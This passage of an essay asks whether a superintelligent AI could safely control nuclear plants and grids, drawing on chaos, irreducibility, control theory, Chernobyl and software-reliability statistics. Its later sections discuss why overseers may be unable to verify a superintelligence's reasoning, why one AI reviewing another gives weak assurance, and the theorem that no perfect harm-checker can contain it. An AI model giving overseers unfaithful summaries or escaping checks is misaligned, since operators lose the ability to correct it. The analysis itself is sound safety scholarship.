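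How much a superintelligence would help in a control room depends on the problem. It would have helped a lot at Three Mile Island, where the stuck valve was not a chaotic problem, but it would help little with forecasting next month's wind. It would probably help most by working out the plant's current condition and what its equipment will do over the next few minutes or hours.

### Computational irreducibility

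Chaos limits prediction because data are never exact. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, argues that prediction can also fail when the data and the rules are both exact, because some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their outcome faster than by running them step by step.

His favourite examples are cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. In one called rule 30, each new cell depends on three cells in the row above: the one directly over it and that cell's two neighbours. The new cell is black if either the left neighbour is black or at least one of the other two is, but not if both conditions hold. Starting from a single black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the first five rows are:

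- 1
- 111
- 11001
- 1101111
- 110010001

A child could continue this pattern with a pencil, but the middle of it soon looks random. Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View* that nobody can "outrun" it, so to learn the colour of the middle cell in row one million, a forecaster would have to do work equivalent to tracing the rows before it.

Parts of the pattern are easy to predict. It follows from the rule that every row after the first begins with two black cells and ends with one. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram calls such regularities pockets of computational reducibility. He thinks every irreducible system has infinitely many of them and that science consists largely of finding them. An AI might find pockets that people have missed, but much of an irreducible system's behaviour would remain outside them.

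Wolfram tested this by training a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. The network was given the top half of each pattern and had to fill in the bottom half. It generally got the simple regions right, but often got the complicated ones only roughly right. More training helped for a while, then the improvement seemed to level off, though Wolfram says he can't rule out further jumps. The network was tiny by current standards, so its failure is weak evidence about a superintelligence. A better system could also learn the rule and run it, which would give perfect answers but still require computing every step.

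Wolfram's general claim rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that nearly all processes that are not obviously simple, including hurricanes, brains and rule 30, are equally sophisticated as computations. This is a conjecture. *Why Stephen Wolfram's research program is a dead end* (2020), a hostile blog post, says the only notable scientific result in his book *A New Kind of Science* is that another automaton, rule 110, can carry out any computation. But that result supports part of his case. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general method can answer every question about what an arbitrary program will eventually do, and the same limit applies to any physical system that can run arbitrary programs.

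Irreducibility would be less of an obstacle in a plant than it sounds. A forecaster that has to simulate every step may still do so much faster than the plant runs. If a computer simulates an hour of a reactor's behaviour in a minute, the operators get 59 minutes' notice, even though the computer skipped no steps. Wolfram also accepts that the equations engineers study most tend not to show irreducibility, with turbulence as a notable exception.

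There may not be enough computing power to examine every possible combination of failures on a power grid. Suppose a grid has 10,000 components and a computer can check a billion combinations a second. It would check every set of three simultaneous failures in about three minutes and every set of four in about five days, but sets of five would take 26 years. A superintelligence wouldn't check them one by one, because it could show that most distant faults don't affect each other, which is the kind of reducibility Wolfram has in mind. Nobody has shown that this method could account for all the combinations.

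The same difficulty is worse when the system being predicted includes people. To simulate a town faster than real time, a forecaster would need a model of everyone in it, and nobody has such a model of even one person.

### A forecaster inside the world it describes

Wolpert's theorems hold even without chaos and with unlimited computing power. David Wolpert, now at the Santa Fe Institute, published them as a NASA researcher in *Physical limits of inference* (2007), claiming to have shown "in a limited sense" that Laplace was wrong. To illustrate the idea, suppose someone asks a plant's AI at 11 o'clock, "Will your display show 'no' at noon?", and the AI must answer by displaying either "yes" or "no" at noon. Either answer will be wrong, because displaying "no" makes "yes" the correct answer, and vice versa.

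Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proves that for every inference device there is something it cannot infer. An inference device has a setup, which includes the question someone puts to it, and a conclusion, which is "yes" or "no". Both depend on the history of the universe, because the device is part of the universe. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity could take, some setup guarantees that the device concludes "yes" when the quantity has that value and "no" when it doesn't. No device can infer its own conclusion in this sense, because for the value "no" it would need a setup that makes it conclude "yes" exactly when it concludes "no".

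The proof makes no assumptions about physical law. It holds in a finite universe without chaos, for a device with unlimited computing power, and even if someone tells the device the future. Adding a second device to answer what the first can't doesn't help, because the pair counts as a single device with its own unanswerable question. By Wolpert's second theorem, two devices that people can set up independently can't both infer each other's conclusions.

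The first theorem shows that each device has some quantities it cannot ascertain, though a different device may be able to. Scientific American's summary of these results makes them sound stronger, as if some quantities cannot be ascertained by any device within the system. Wolpert also rejects the popular claim that no prediction can allow for the effect of its own announcement. Control engineers routinely deal with such effects.

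The theorem gives no reason to think that a reactor core's temperature is unknowable. The temperature at noon depends on what an AI controller does before noon, but the AI can take its own plans into account. The paradox would arise only if an engineer wired the plant to do the opposite of whatever the AI forecast, which nobody would want.

People can behave like that, however. An operator who resents the AI might do the opposite of what it says he will do. On a grid, a public forecast of a shortage at six o'clock may lead power stations to start up and prevent it. If several companies use AIs to bid in an electricity market, each AI will try to predict the others, and by the second theorem no two independent ones can be guaranteed to infer each other's conclusions. They might still make few mistakes, and an owner could accept an AI that was sometimes wrong about its rivals' bids. Wolpert's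 result rules out the all-knowing intelligence Laplace described, but it does little to weaken the claim that an AI could know enough about a reactor.

### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, make the broadest argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They claim that an AI equal to a human being is mathematically impossible, because the brain is a complex system and nobody can model such systems well enough to reproduce them in a computer. If they are right, there will be no superintelligence to run critical infrastructure. Even if their conclusion about AI is wrong, their premise about complex systems matters, because a plant's surroundings are complex too.

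Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, sets out the seven features that they attribute to complex systems:

- The system's parts, and the kinds of parts it has, change over time.
- Different parts interact in different ways, and a part's role can change.
- All four basic physical forces are typically at work: gravity, electromagnetism, and the strong and weak nuclear forces.
- Averages over the states the system could be in don't reveal the path it will take.
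- A steady supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
- The boundary between the system and its environment keeps shifting.
- The system is chaotic.

They contrast these with what they call logic systems, which follow strict rules and behave in ways people can predict almost exactly. Smith told the University at Buffalo's news service in 2022 that machine learning can beat people in "completely rule-determined confined settings" but can't discover the rules of just any activity in an open environment. The mathematical proofs AI systems have produced since don't refute him, because formal mathematics is about as rule-determined as a setting can be. The book's argument that machines will never master human language has held up less well.

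Critics deny that the conclusion follows. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, says Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics. To prove more, they would have to rule out every kind of model anyone might invent. He also notes that a textbook they cite on complex systems rejects the view that such systems are incomprehensible. Saba, in another review, replies that engineers can build systems they cannot model, such as a program that rewrites itself as it runs, which may be impossible to analyze mathematically.

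Simon questions the claim that people cope with complex systems in a way machines can't. He argues that people don't really cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes, or if they do, they use rough computer models to help. Either way, coping doesn't require an accurate model of the whole system. He also cites NASA's recent asteroid missions as evidence that people find good enough approximations when they want to. That example is less convincing, since a spacecraft moving under gravity is much closer to a logic system than a city is.

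A system can have several of the seven features and still be modelled, as a reactor core shows. The strong force holds together the nuclei that split, the weak force causes much of the radioactive decay that heats the fuel after shutdown, electromagnetism governs the chemistry, and gravity pulls down the control rods. The core also has a steady source of energy, and its materials change as the fuel burns. Physicists still predict its normal behaviour very well because its boundary is fixed and they have measured how its materials interact.

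A national grid comes closer to fitting the description. Companies connect solar panels, batteries and data centres, regulators rewrite the market rules, and customers change their habits, so records from ten years ago describe a somewhat different system. The society around the grid arguably has all seven features. People can also invent things that appear in no record, such as a new way to attack a substation.

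Rapaport's most practical objection is that an AI doesn't have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, and he replies that the cars only need to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. That standard works for cars because crashes are common enough to count. Core-damage accidents at nuclear reactors are too rare for that, so a regulator has to rely on a model of conditions that may change within 20 years. A superintelligence could model the reactor far better than today's engineers do, but it would still need to estimate how often droughts, cyberattacks and badly managed repairs will affect the plant as society changes. Past frequencies may be a poor guide to that for both human engineers and AI.

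## The case that safe control needs only partial knowledge

A household thermostat keeps a room warm all winter without a weather forecast. It uses a simple form of feedback control, turning the heating on whenever the room is too cold, whether the cause was a cold front or an open window. People who take the third position think a hazardous plant can be run on the same principle. They can accept everything in the previous section about the limits of prediction, because feedback control rarely depends on predicting that far ahead.

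Keeping a house warm does require some knowledge of the weather. Suppose a house loses 250 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and its boiler can supply 10,000 watts. The boiler can hold the house at 20°C until the outside temperature falls below −20°C. At −30°C the house would settle at 10°C, even with a perfect thermostat. The designer therefore has to know that it practically never gets colder than −20°C, but nobody has to know when the cold nights will come.

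Feedback also compensates for errors in the designer's model. Suppose a cold spell would cool a room by 10 degrees if the heating did not change. A controller with no thermometer could calculate how much extra heat to supply, but if the heater is half as strong as modeled, the room ends up 5 degrees too cold. A feedback controller supplies heat in proportion to the error it measures. If each degree of error produces enough heat to warm the room by 99 degrees, the loop has a gain of 99, and the remaining error is 10 / (1 + 99), or 0.1 degrees. If the heater is half as strong, the gain falls to 49.5 and the error is only about 0.2 degrees.

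### Enough responses for the disturbances

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, worked out in the 1950s what any regulator must have. His law of requisite variety compares the number of disturbances that can strike a system with the number of responses the regulator can make:

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

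If a plant can have 12 kinds of fault and its controller has only four possible responses, the faults will lead to at least three different outcomes. The controller would need 12 responses to get the same good outcome every time.

The formula doesn't include intelligence. A superintelligence that can set a valve to four positions has four responses, the same as a human operator with that valve. It may choose among them much better, but it can't make a response that requires a pump the plant doesn't have.

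The law assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Engineers can often design systems in which this is false. In a nuclear reactor, dropping the control rods is a single response that deals with hundreds of different faults, because nearly all of them require stopping the chain reaction. Removing the heat afterwards takes a greater variety of responses, since the right source of water and power depends on what has broken.

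### Does a good regulator need a model?

A much-cited theorem seems to count against the view that safe control needs only partial knowledge. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that a regulator must model the system it regulates. If a controller had to model everything it controls, safe control of a complicated plant would need complicated knowledge.

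Their proof covers less than that. They imagine a system that can be in various states and a regulator that can take various actions, where the state and action together determine the outcome. They call regulation successful if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same thing happens every time.

If an optimal regulator in the same state sometimes took an action that led to outcome A and sometimes one that led to outcome B, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing whichever is already more common overall. But an optimal regulator already has the lowest possible entropy, so all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it needs only one of them. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one fixed action for each state of the system, which is all Conant and Ashby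 mean by calling it a model.

By this standard, a two-column table of temperatures and heater settings is a model of a house, even though it contains nothing about walls or weather. In the proof, the regulator can also respond directly to the system's true state, so it never has to infer that state from incomplete readings, which was the hard part at Three Mile Island. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee safety, because a regulator that caused the same core meltdown every time would have an outcome entropy of zero.

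Conant and Ashby acknowledge one of the gaps, saying that some optimal regulators may not be models but that these are "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that the theorem doesn't strictly establish the claim in the original paper's title. They credit the mathematician John Baez and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth with making the point earlier, in blog posts of 2016 and 2021. Even so, more than 1,700 works have cited Conant and Ashby's paper, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*.

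Wentworth also proved a stronger version, in which a regulator receives information about the system, must store it in a limited memory, and only then is given one of many possible tasks. If the tasks are varied enough that every difference in that information matters to at least one of them, the most compact memory that still allows the best choices must hold the regulator's full set of probabilities for the system's state, which deserves to be called a model. The result doesn't cover controllers with a single narrow job, including most of the loops in a power station. An AI that had to direct the response to any emergency would come much closer to meeting its conditions, as would the agents in the world-model theorems of Richens and his colleagues.

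Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, but it allows the regulator's model to be trivial. In their definition of regulation, an observer chooses a set of acceptable conditions, such as a room temperature between 19°C and 25°C. The controller is a good regulator if those conditions include a set of states that the controller and its surroundings together never leave once they are in it. An engineer who proves that such a set exists knows that a system starting there will always stay within acceptable conditions, without having to forecast its path. They prove the theorem for systems that move in discrete steps without randomness, and a real plant would need an allowance for disturbances.

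Knowing more still helps. Conant and Ashby distinguish a regulator that responds to errors, as a thermostat does, from one that responds to their causes. The first kind can never remove all variation, because an error has to occur before it acts. In their example of the second kind, nerves in a cow's skin detect a blast of icy air and its body makes more heat before its blood has cooled at all, so its temperature can even rise slightly. They call control by error alone "primitive and demonstrably inferior". A superintelligence could anticipate many errors in a plant, for instance by raising cooling as soon as it saw that a pump was about to fail. The plant would need enough margin to absorb unanticipated errors until feedback corrected them.

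### Information in instalments

Some systems are unstable, which means that errors in them grow unless something corrects them. In certain chemical reactors, for example, heat speeds up the reaction and the reaction gives off more heat. The data-rate theorem states how much a controller has to learn about such a system to keep it in check. If an error in a single variable is multiplied by a at each step, where a is more than 1, the controller needs

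more than log₂ a bits of information per step

Several groups proved versions of this around 2000, including Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter.

Suppose a = 2, so errors double every minute, and a controller has narrowed the temperature in a chemical reactor to a band 1 degree wide. A minute later the band is 2 degrees wide. One bit of information, showing whether the temperature is in the upper or lower half, brings it back to 1 degree, and the controller can then adjust the cooling to centre the band on the target. So one bit a minute only keeps pace with the growing error. With two bits a minute, the controller can tell which quarter of the band the temperature is in, and the uncertainty halves every minute.

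In a real plant, new disturbances keep arriving. If they add 0.1 degrees to the band each minute, the band keeps widening when the controller gets only one bit a minute. With two bits, the band just before each reading settles at 0.2 degrees, and with three bits at about 0.13. An ordinary digital sensor supplies 10 or more bits per reading and takes many readings a second.

The contrast with forecasting is clearest on the pinball table from the previous section, where each bounce multiplies an error by 5. Forecasting 12 bounces requires about 28 bits of information about the ball's position from a single measurement. The same error growth limits a controller, but one that could see and nudge the ball after every bounce would need only a little over 2.3 bits each time and could continue indefinitely.

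In a system with many variables, a controller needs information only about the errors that grow, because the others die away by themselves. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the general rule for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. The controller needs more bits per step than the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the growth factors for the unstable modes, which are the patterns of error that grow. A plant could have 1,000 variables and only two such modes, and if each of these doubled at every step, the controller would need just over two bits per step.

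The theorem assumes that the controller already has the right value of a, that its actuators can make any correction, and that messages arrive intact. For noisy links, *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, by Anant Sahai and Mitter, sets a stricter requirement, because a message that becomes reliable only after a long delay is little use to a controller whose errors are growing. Real plants are also nonlinear, which makes keeping a system near one operating point a fundamentally different problem from bringing it back from anywhere. In linear systems, the two problems have the same answer.

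### Steering a chaotic system

Chaotic systems can be controlled in the same way. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed corrections can hold a chaotic system in a regular pattern. Such a system repeatedly passes close to steady states and repeating cycles that it could stay in forever if nothing disturbed it, but these are unstable, so it always drifts away again. The method is to wait until the system comes near one of them and then keep cancelling the drift.

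A textbook model of an insect population shows how little force this takes. Let x be the population as a fraction of the largest possible, and suppose that

next year's x = 3.9 × x × (1 − x)

At a breeding rate of 3.9, the population jumps about chaotically from year to year. A population of exactly 0.7436 would stay there, but near that value any deviation becomes 1.9 times as large each year and changes sign. If somebody can alter the breeding rate by up to 0.1 in either direction, changing it by ten times the deviation cancels the drift almost exactly. For example, if the population is 0.01 too high, a breeding rate of 4.0 for one year reduces the error to about 0.0008, and the next correction is more than ten times smaller.

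The manager needs three facts for this: the steady value, how fast deviations from it grow, and how strongly the breeding rate affects them. The manager can estimate all three from past population records, without being able to forecast the population 20 years ahead. But because the adjustments are so small, it may take decades for the population to come close enough to the steady value for control to begin. If the counting stops, the remaining error of 0.0008 grows past 0.01 within four years, and the permitted corrections are then too weak to bring the population back.

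Readers of Heninger and Johnson argued over this point in the comments. One said chaotic systems are steerable, because someone who knew such a system precisely enough could direct it with an arbitrarily weak influence. Another replied that this takes continual intervention, since the controller can no longer steer a chaotic system after losing contact with it. The second commenter added that other controllers with faster feedback can cancel an intervention even if they are much less intelligent. On a power grid, for instance, simple automatic equipment at thousands of sites would counteract many of a central AI's small adjustments.

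Controlling a plant by feedback therefore requires much less prediction than Laplace's intelligence would have supplied, but it requires more sensing and actuation, and enough margin to absorb errors until the controller corrects them. The plant also depends on the controller working without interruption.

### What no controller can remove

Feedback can make the effects of some disturbances worse. A person adjusting a shower with a long pipe often overshoots, first too hot and then too cold, because each correction arrives late. Engineers measure the effect of feedback at a given frequency with the sensitivity, S, which is the size of the deviation with feedback divided by its size without. An S of 0.1 means feedback reduces the deviation to a tenth, and an S of 2 means feedback doubles it.

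Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found in the 1940s that a controller can't make the sensitivity small everywhere. In its modern form, which also covers unstable systems, his integral is:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates of the unstable modes)

Here ω is frequency in radians per second, and a mode with growth rate p grows as exp(pt). If nothing in the loop is unstable, the right-hand side is zero, so reductions at some frequencies exactly balance increases at others. An unstable mode makes the total increase exceed the total reduction.

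The result holds for every controller that stabilises the system, provided the system is linear, has one input and one output, and responds weakly enough to fast signals. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) states the last condition as at least two more poles than zeros, so the loop's response falls at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency. Engineers call the trade-off the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it in another. A companion paper by Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) derives the same kind of constraint for systems that work in discrete steps, so it applies to digital controllers too.

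*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the published text of a 1989 lecture by the control engineer Gunter Stein, explains why a designer can't make the increase negligible by spreading it over an infinite range of high frequencies. Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it. Above some frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth, a real loop no longer follows its design closely, because motors are slow, structures bend and models are inaccurate. Nearly all the trading therefore has to happen below that frequency.

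This gives a simple estimate. If the available bandwidth is Ω and there is one unstable mode with growth rate p, then the average of ln|S| between zero and Ω must be about πp/Ω. The peak can't be lower than the average, so

peak amplification ≥ exp(πp / Ω), approximately

For a mode that grows at p = 1 per second, or 2.7-fold every second, the best possible results are:

| Available bandwidth Ω, in radians per second | Smallest possible peak amplification |
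|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 23 |

With a bandwidth of 10, some disturbances end up at least 40 per cent larger than if the loop left them alone. With a bandwidth of 2, some end up nearly five times as large, and a small design error could make the loop unstable. These figures are the same whether the controller is a superintelligence or a simple electronic circuit.

Delay reduces the bandwidth. At p = 1 per second, an error grows about 20-fold in three seconds. An AI that spent three seconds reasoning about each reading would therefore be a poor choice to stabilise such a process, however well it reasoned. A fast, simple control loop would do better, and the AI could set the loop's targets.

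### An aircraft at the limit

Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some speeds, an uncorrected pitch away from level flight would grow at a rate of 6 per second, so controlling it was like balancing a stick about a foot long. The sensors worked well up to about 120 radians per second, the air flow was predictable up to 100, and the hydraulic actuators worked up to 70. But the computers worked only up to 30 to 40, and the fuselage began to bend at about 40, in a way that varied with fuel load and manoeuvres.

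With an available bandwidth of 40, the formula gives a minimum peak of 1.6. The designers also wanted good control of slow disturbances, which raised the peak to about 1.75, too high to meet the usual military safety margins. Several teams used advanced design software but could not find an acceptable controller because none existed. The X-29 flew only after it was exempted from the normal specification, though it then completed 374 test flights without incident. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate.

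A superintelligence might have done somewhat better, because knowledge still matters to feedback control. Part of the limit came from not knowing exactly how the fuselage would bend, and a better model could have raised the usable bandwidth a little. But to get far beyond 40, the engineers would have needed faster computers and a stiffer aircraft, or a less unstable one.

Limited actuators cause another problem, which the integral doesn't capture. If an error grows at p times its own size per second, and the actuator can push it back by at most U per second, no controller can recover from an error larger than U/p, so the loop is stable only near its operating point. The prototype of Sweden's JAS-39 Gripen fighter crashed on landing in February 1989 because its control surfaces couldn't move as fast as the control program required. Engineers rewrote the program, but a second Gripen crashed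 for similar reasons in August 1993. A third version of the program solved the problem.

An unstable plant also needs a controller that practically never fails. According to Stein, even the best electronic equipment fails once in 1,000 to 10,000 operating hours, so engineers install several channels and take a majority vote. If each of three channels has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, at least two fail in the same hour about three times in a million, provided the failures are independent. A design error shared by all three could make them fail together (a common-cause failure), so the X-29 carried three simple analogue backups behind its three digital channels.

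Voting between redundant channels gets harder as controllers get more sophisticated. Channels that learn from slightly different sensor noise drift apart, until comparing them can't distinguish a faulty channel from a healthy one. Three copies of an AI that kept learning on the job could have this problem. Three identical copies fed the same data would agree even when they were all wrong.

### Chernobyl

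The 1986 Chernobyl accident shows what can happen when a plant leaves the conditions its control loops were designed for. Most reactors steady themselves as they heat up, as the European Nuclear Society's *A Nuclear Reactor* explains, but Chernobyl's could do the opposite. It used graphite to slow its neutrons, while its cooling water absorbed some of them. When water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction sped up and made more steam. Other effects outweighed this one at the full output of 3,200 megawatts of heat but not at low power, and the rules forbade sustained running below 700 megawatts.

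The crew wanted to test whether a turbine could power some of the plant's pumps as it coasted to a stop. Stein describes what followed as a failure of control:

- While switching to different power detectors, an operator neglected to turn on the automatic power hold. Output fell to 30 megawatts, and the crew pulled out control rods to bring it back to 200.
- A heavy flow of feedwater then suppressed the steam and weakened the reaction, so more rods came out to compensate. Six to eight remained in the core, though the rules required at least 30.
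- The crew disconnected several automatic shutdown signals so that they wouldn't interrupt the test.
- When the operator reduced the feedwater, steam returned. The automatic controller kept the power steady, but only just, with its rods moving as fast as they could.
- The test began, steam built up in the core, and the controller drove in all three of its available banks of rods at full speed. Power still rose to an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated output.

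Stein estimates a growth rate of 1.5 to 2 per second from the final surge at Chernobyl. That would make the reactor as unstable as a ten-foot broomstick balanced on end, which most people can keep upright, so a fast enough actuator could have controlled it. But a control rod took roughly 18 seconds to travel the height of the core. Even at the lower growth rate, an unchecked error would have doubled about 39 times during that time.

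Stein relied on a 1986 seminar, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group has since updated its findings in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993). Investigators now give weight to a design fault that Stein doesn't mention. The control rods had graphite sections below them, and when a rod started down from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. An emergency shutdown could therefore increase the power there for the first few seconds. According to the timeline in NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry journal, an operator pressed the shutdown button at 1:23:40 a.m., and alarms for a rapid rise in power came on three seconds later. The magazine reports that experts still disagree about whether the shutdown started the surge or whether the slowing pumps had already done so by letting the water boil.

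This weakens Stein's conclusion that the reactor could have shut down in time if the crew had left the automatic shutdown signals connected. With so few rods in the core, an earlier shutdown might also have begun by raising the power. The protection system was supposed to work without anyone diagnosing the problem, but in the state the crew had created, it raised the power first.

Stein's other criticism stands. The designers knew that low power was dangerous, yet they relied on written rules to keep operators away from it when they could have built equipment that enforced the limit. A supporter of control by partial knowledge can conclude that engineers should find the region in which the loops and the protection system work, and build hardware that keeps the plant inside it, without having to foresee what the plant would do elsewhere. This still requires knowing where that region ends,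 and at Chernobyl its edge depended on the graphite below the rods as well as on the power level. The feedback loop couldn't have revealed this, because it measured the reactor's power, which gave no indication of what the rods would do when the operators inserted them all at once.

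## The case that knowledge is not enough for trust

A superintelligence in Chernobyl's control room might have worked out that lowering all the control rods at once would raise the power before cutting it. The station's managers would still have needed a reason to believe the system and a reason to think it would use its knowledge to protect the reactor. Supporters of the fourth position argue that testing, expert review and a record of safe operation can't provide those reasons when the controller is much cleverer than its owners.

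### What a clean record shows

The most natural evidence is time without an accident. Suppose an AI causes accidents at random, at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that it causes none in n years is exp(−λn), which falls to about 5 per cent when λn reaches 3. So after n years without an accident, its owners can be 95 per cent confident only that

accident rate ≤ 3 / n per year, approximately

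If an AI ran one plant for ten years without an accident, its accident rate could still be as high as 0.3 a year, or about one accident every three years. To show a rate below one in 100,000 reactor-years, the objective that several regulators set for new plants, the AI would need about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident. All the world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years since the 1950s, and cores melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. An AI running all of today's roughly 400 reactors would need about 750 years to reach 300,000 reactor-years. A single accident would raise the requirement to about 470,000.

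Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how confident an observer should be in a critical computer system that has never failed. If the observer starts with no opinion about the system, and it has run for a time t₀ without failing, then

chance of running for a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

By this rule, an AI that has run for ten years without failing has an even chance of lasting ten more, and a one in seven chance of lasting another 60. An observer can be much more confident than that only if they were already confident before seeing the record. For example, if people test a system for 1,000 hours and want to conclude that it has even odds of running for a million, they essentially have to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

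Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA, made similar calculations for systems such as flight computers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A typical target for these systems is a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A computer that met this target would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

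Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose average time between failures rose nearly fourfold as engineers repaired it, but that took almost 12 times as much testing. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious engineer counts only the running time since the latest repair. By that standard, an AI whose developer retrains it every few months would never build up a long record.

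Regulators license nuclear reactors even though no reactor has 300,000 years of clean operation behind it either. They rely on probabilistic risk assessment, which works for pumps and valves because physical parts mostly behave continuously. A pipe that holds at twice its normal pressure will hold at normal pressure, so a designer can add a margin and test it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that complex software usually has no equivalent of pressure. It fails on particular combinations of inputs that may look ordinary, so a designer can't add a margin in the same way. There is no reason to expect this to be easier with a large AI.

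The owners could also ask only that the AI do better than people. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk. But reactor crews' safety record is hard to beat. If their errors caused one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, an AI would need 30,000 accident-free reactor-years to show that it was no worse, which is still more than the world has accumulated.

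### Faster than real time

A simulator can stage emergencies far more often than a plant has them. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system has to respond only once a month, and a computer can test each response in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to show that the system meets the target. Testing a flight computer to the same target would take more than a million years.

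Equipment that shuts down a reactor acts about that rarely. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that the protection system at Sizewell B, a British reactor, was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands. The requirement for a newer British design was 100 times stricter. By the 3/n rule, meeting these requirements would take 30 million tests without a failure for Sizewell B and 3 billion for the newer design. At one test a second, one computer could finish the first set in about a year, and 100 computers could finish the second in the same time.

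So computing time need not be the obstacle for simple equipment. Littlewood and Strigini say the doubt is then about the test equipment and the "oracle" that decides whether each response was right. Suppose engineers are 99 per cent sure that their simulator is faithful, and an AI completes three million simulated years in it without an accident. If the simulator is faithful, the AI's accident rate is at most about one in a million years. Suppose the rate is one in 1,000 years if the simulator is not faithful, perhaps because of completeness uncertainty. Averaged over both possibilities, the rate is about one in 91,000 years. About nine-tenths of that comes from the 1 per cent doubt about the simulator, so another 30 million simulated years would hardly change it.

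In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) surveys research on the learned models that AI systems use to predict the effects of their actions. Yu concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't make such a system safe. Errors can also come from its sensors, its memory, and the way it scores and carries out plans.

Finding an oracle, a way to judge whether a response is correct, is a particular problem with a superintelligence. The trainers know the right answer in a rehearsed emergency, but the owner is buying the AI for emergencies that nobody has rehearsed. If its response to one of those differs from what the trainers would have done, they may have no way to tell whether it has made a mistake or seen something they missed.

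### Reasons that nobody can follow

An AI might tell a shift supervisor to close a valve that the written procedure says to leave open, and when she asks why, produce 2,000 pages of analysis. If she follows only the advice she can verify, the plant gets little more than human judgement, but if she follows all of it, her review is a formality. The AI could give her a one-page summary, but she can't tell whether it is faithful unless she can follow the full analysis.

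The checking problem is that reviewers cannot audit reasoning they do not understand, and a better system produces such reasoning more often.

People already rely on experts, such as pilots and surgeons, whose reasoning they can't check. Other pilots and surgeons can check it, and they do so in training, in licensing and after accidents. A superintelligence would have no human peers to do this. Its owners could ask another AI to review it, but then they would need a reason to trust the reviewer. *If Anyone Builds It* likewise argues that an AI used to align another AI would already have to be very capable and very well aligned, and that people have no good way to evaluate what it proposes.

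Agreement between two AIs would also be weaker evidence than it looks. Engineers have had separate teams write the same critical program and then compared the outputs. Littlewood and Strigini report that this improves reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two AIs that learned from much the same data would probably share more blind spots than two teams of programmers do.

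The problem doesn't apply to every answer, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. At Three Mile Island, once somebody suggested that the relief valve was open, the crew could check by closing the second valve in the line and watching the pressure. An AI that gave operators advice they could check like this would be useful even if its reasoning was hard to follow. The problem is greatest for decisions that can't be tested quickly and safely, such as whether to release radioactive steam now or hope that the cooling comes back.

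### What computability theory rules out

Some researchers have tried to prove that the checking problem has no solution. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, consider a perfect harm-checker, which would take any program and any input and decide correctly whether running them would harm people. They show in three steps that it can't exist:

1. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever.
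2. Take any program T and write a new one that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if T halts.
3. A perfect harm-checker, applied to the new program, would therefore reveal whether T halts. Since nothing can do that for every T, there is no perfect harm-checker.

Rice's theorem is more general and covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

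The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It applies to a checker that is right about every possible program. A checker could instead answer "safe", "unsafe" or "can't tell", and the owner of a plant could refuse to run anything in the third group. This checker could avoid approving any harmful program, though it would block some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude it because they define containment as stopping harmful programs and letting all others run.

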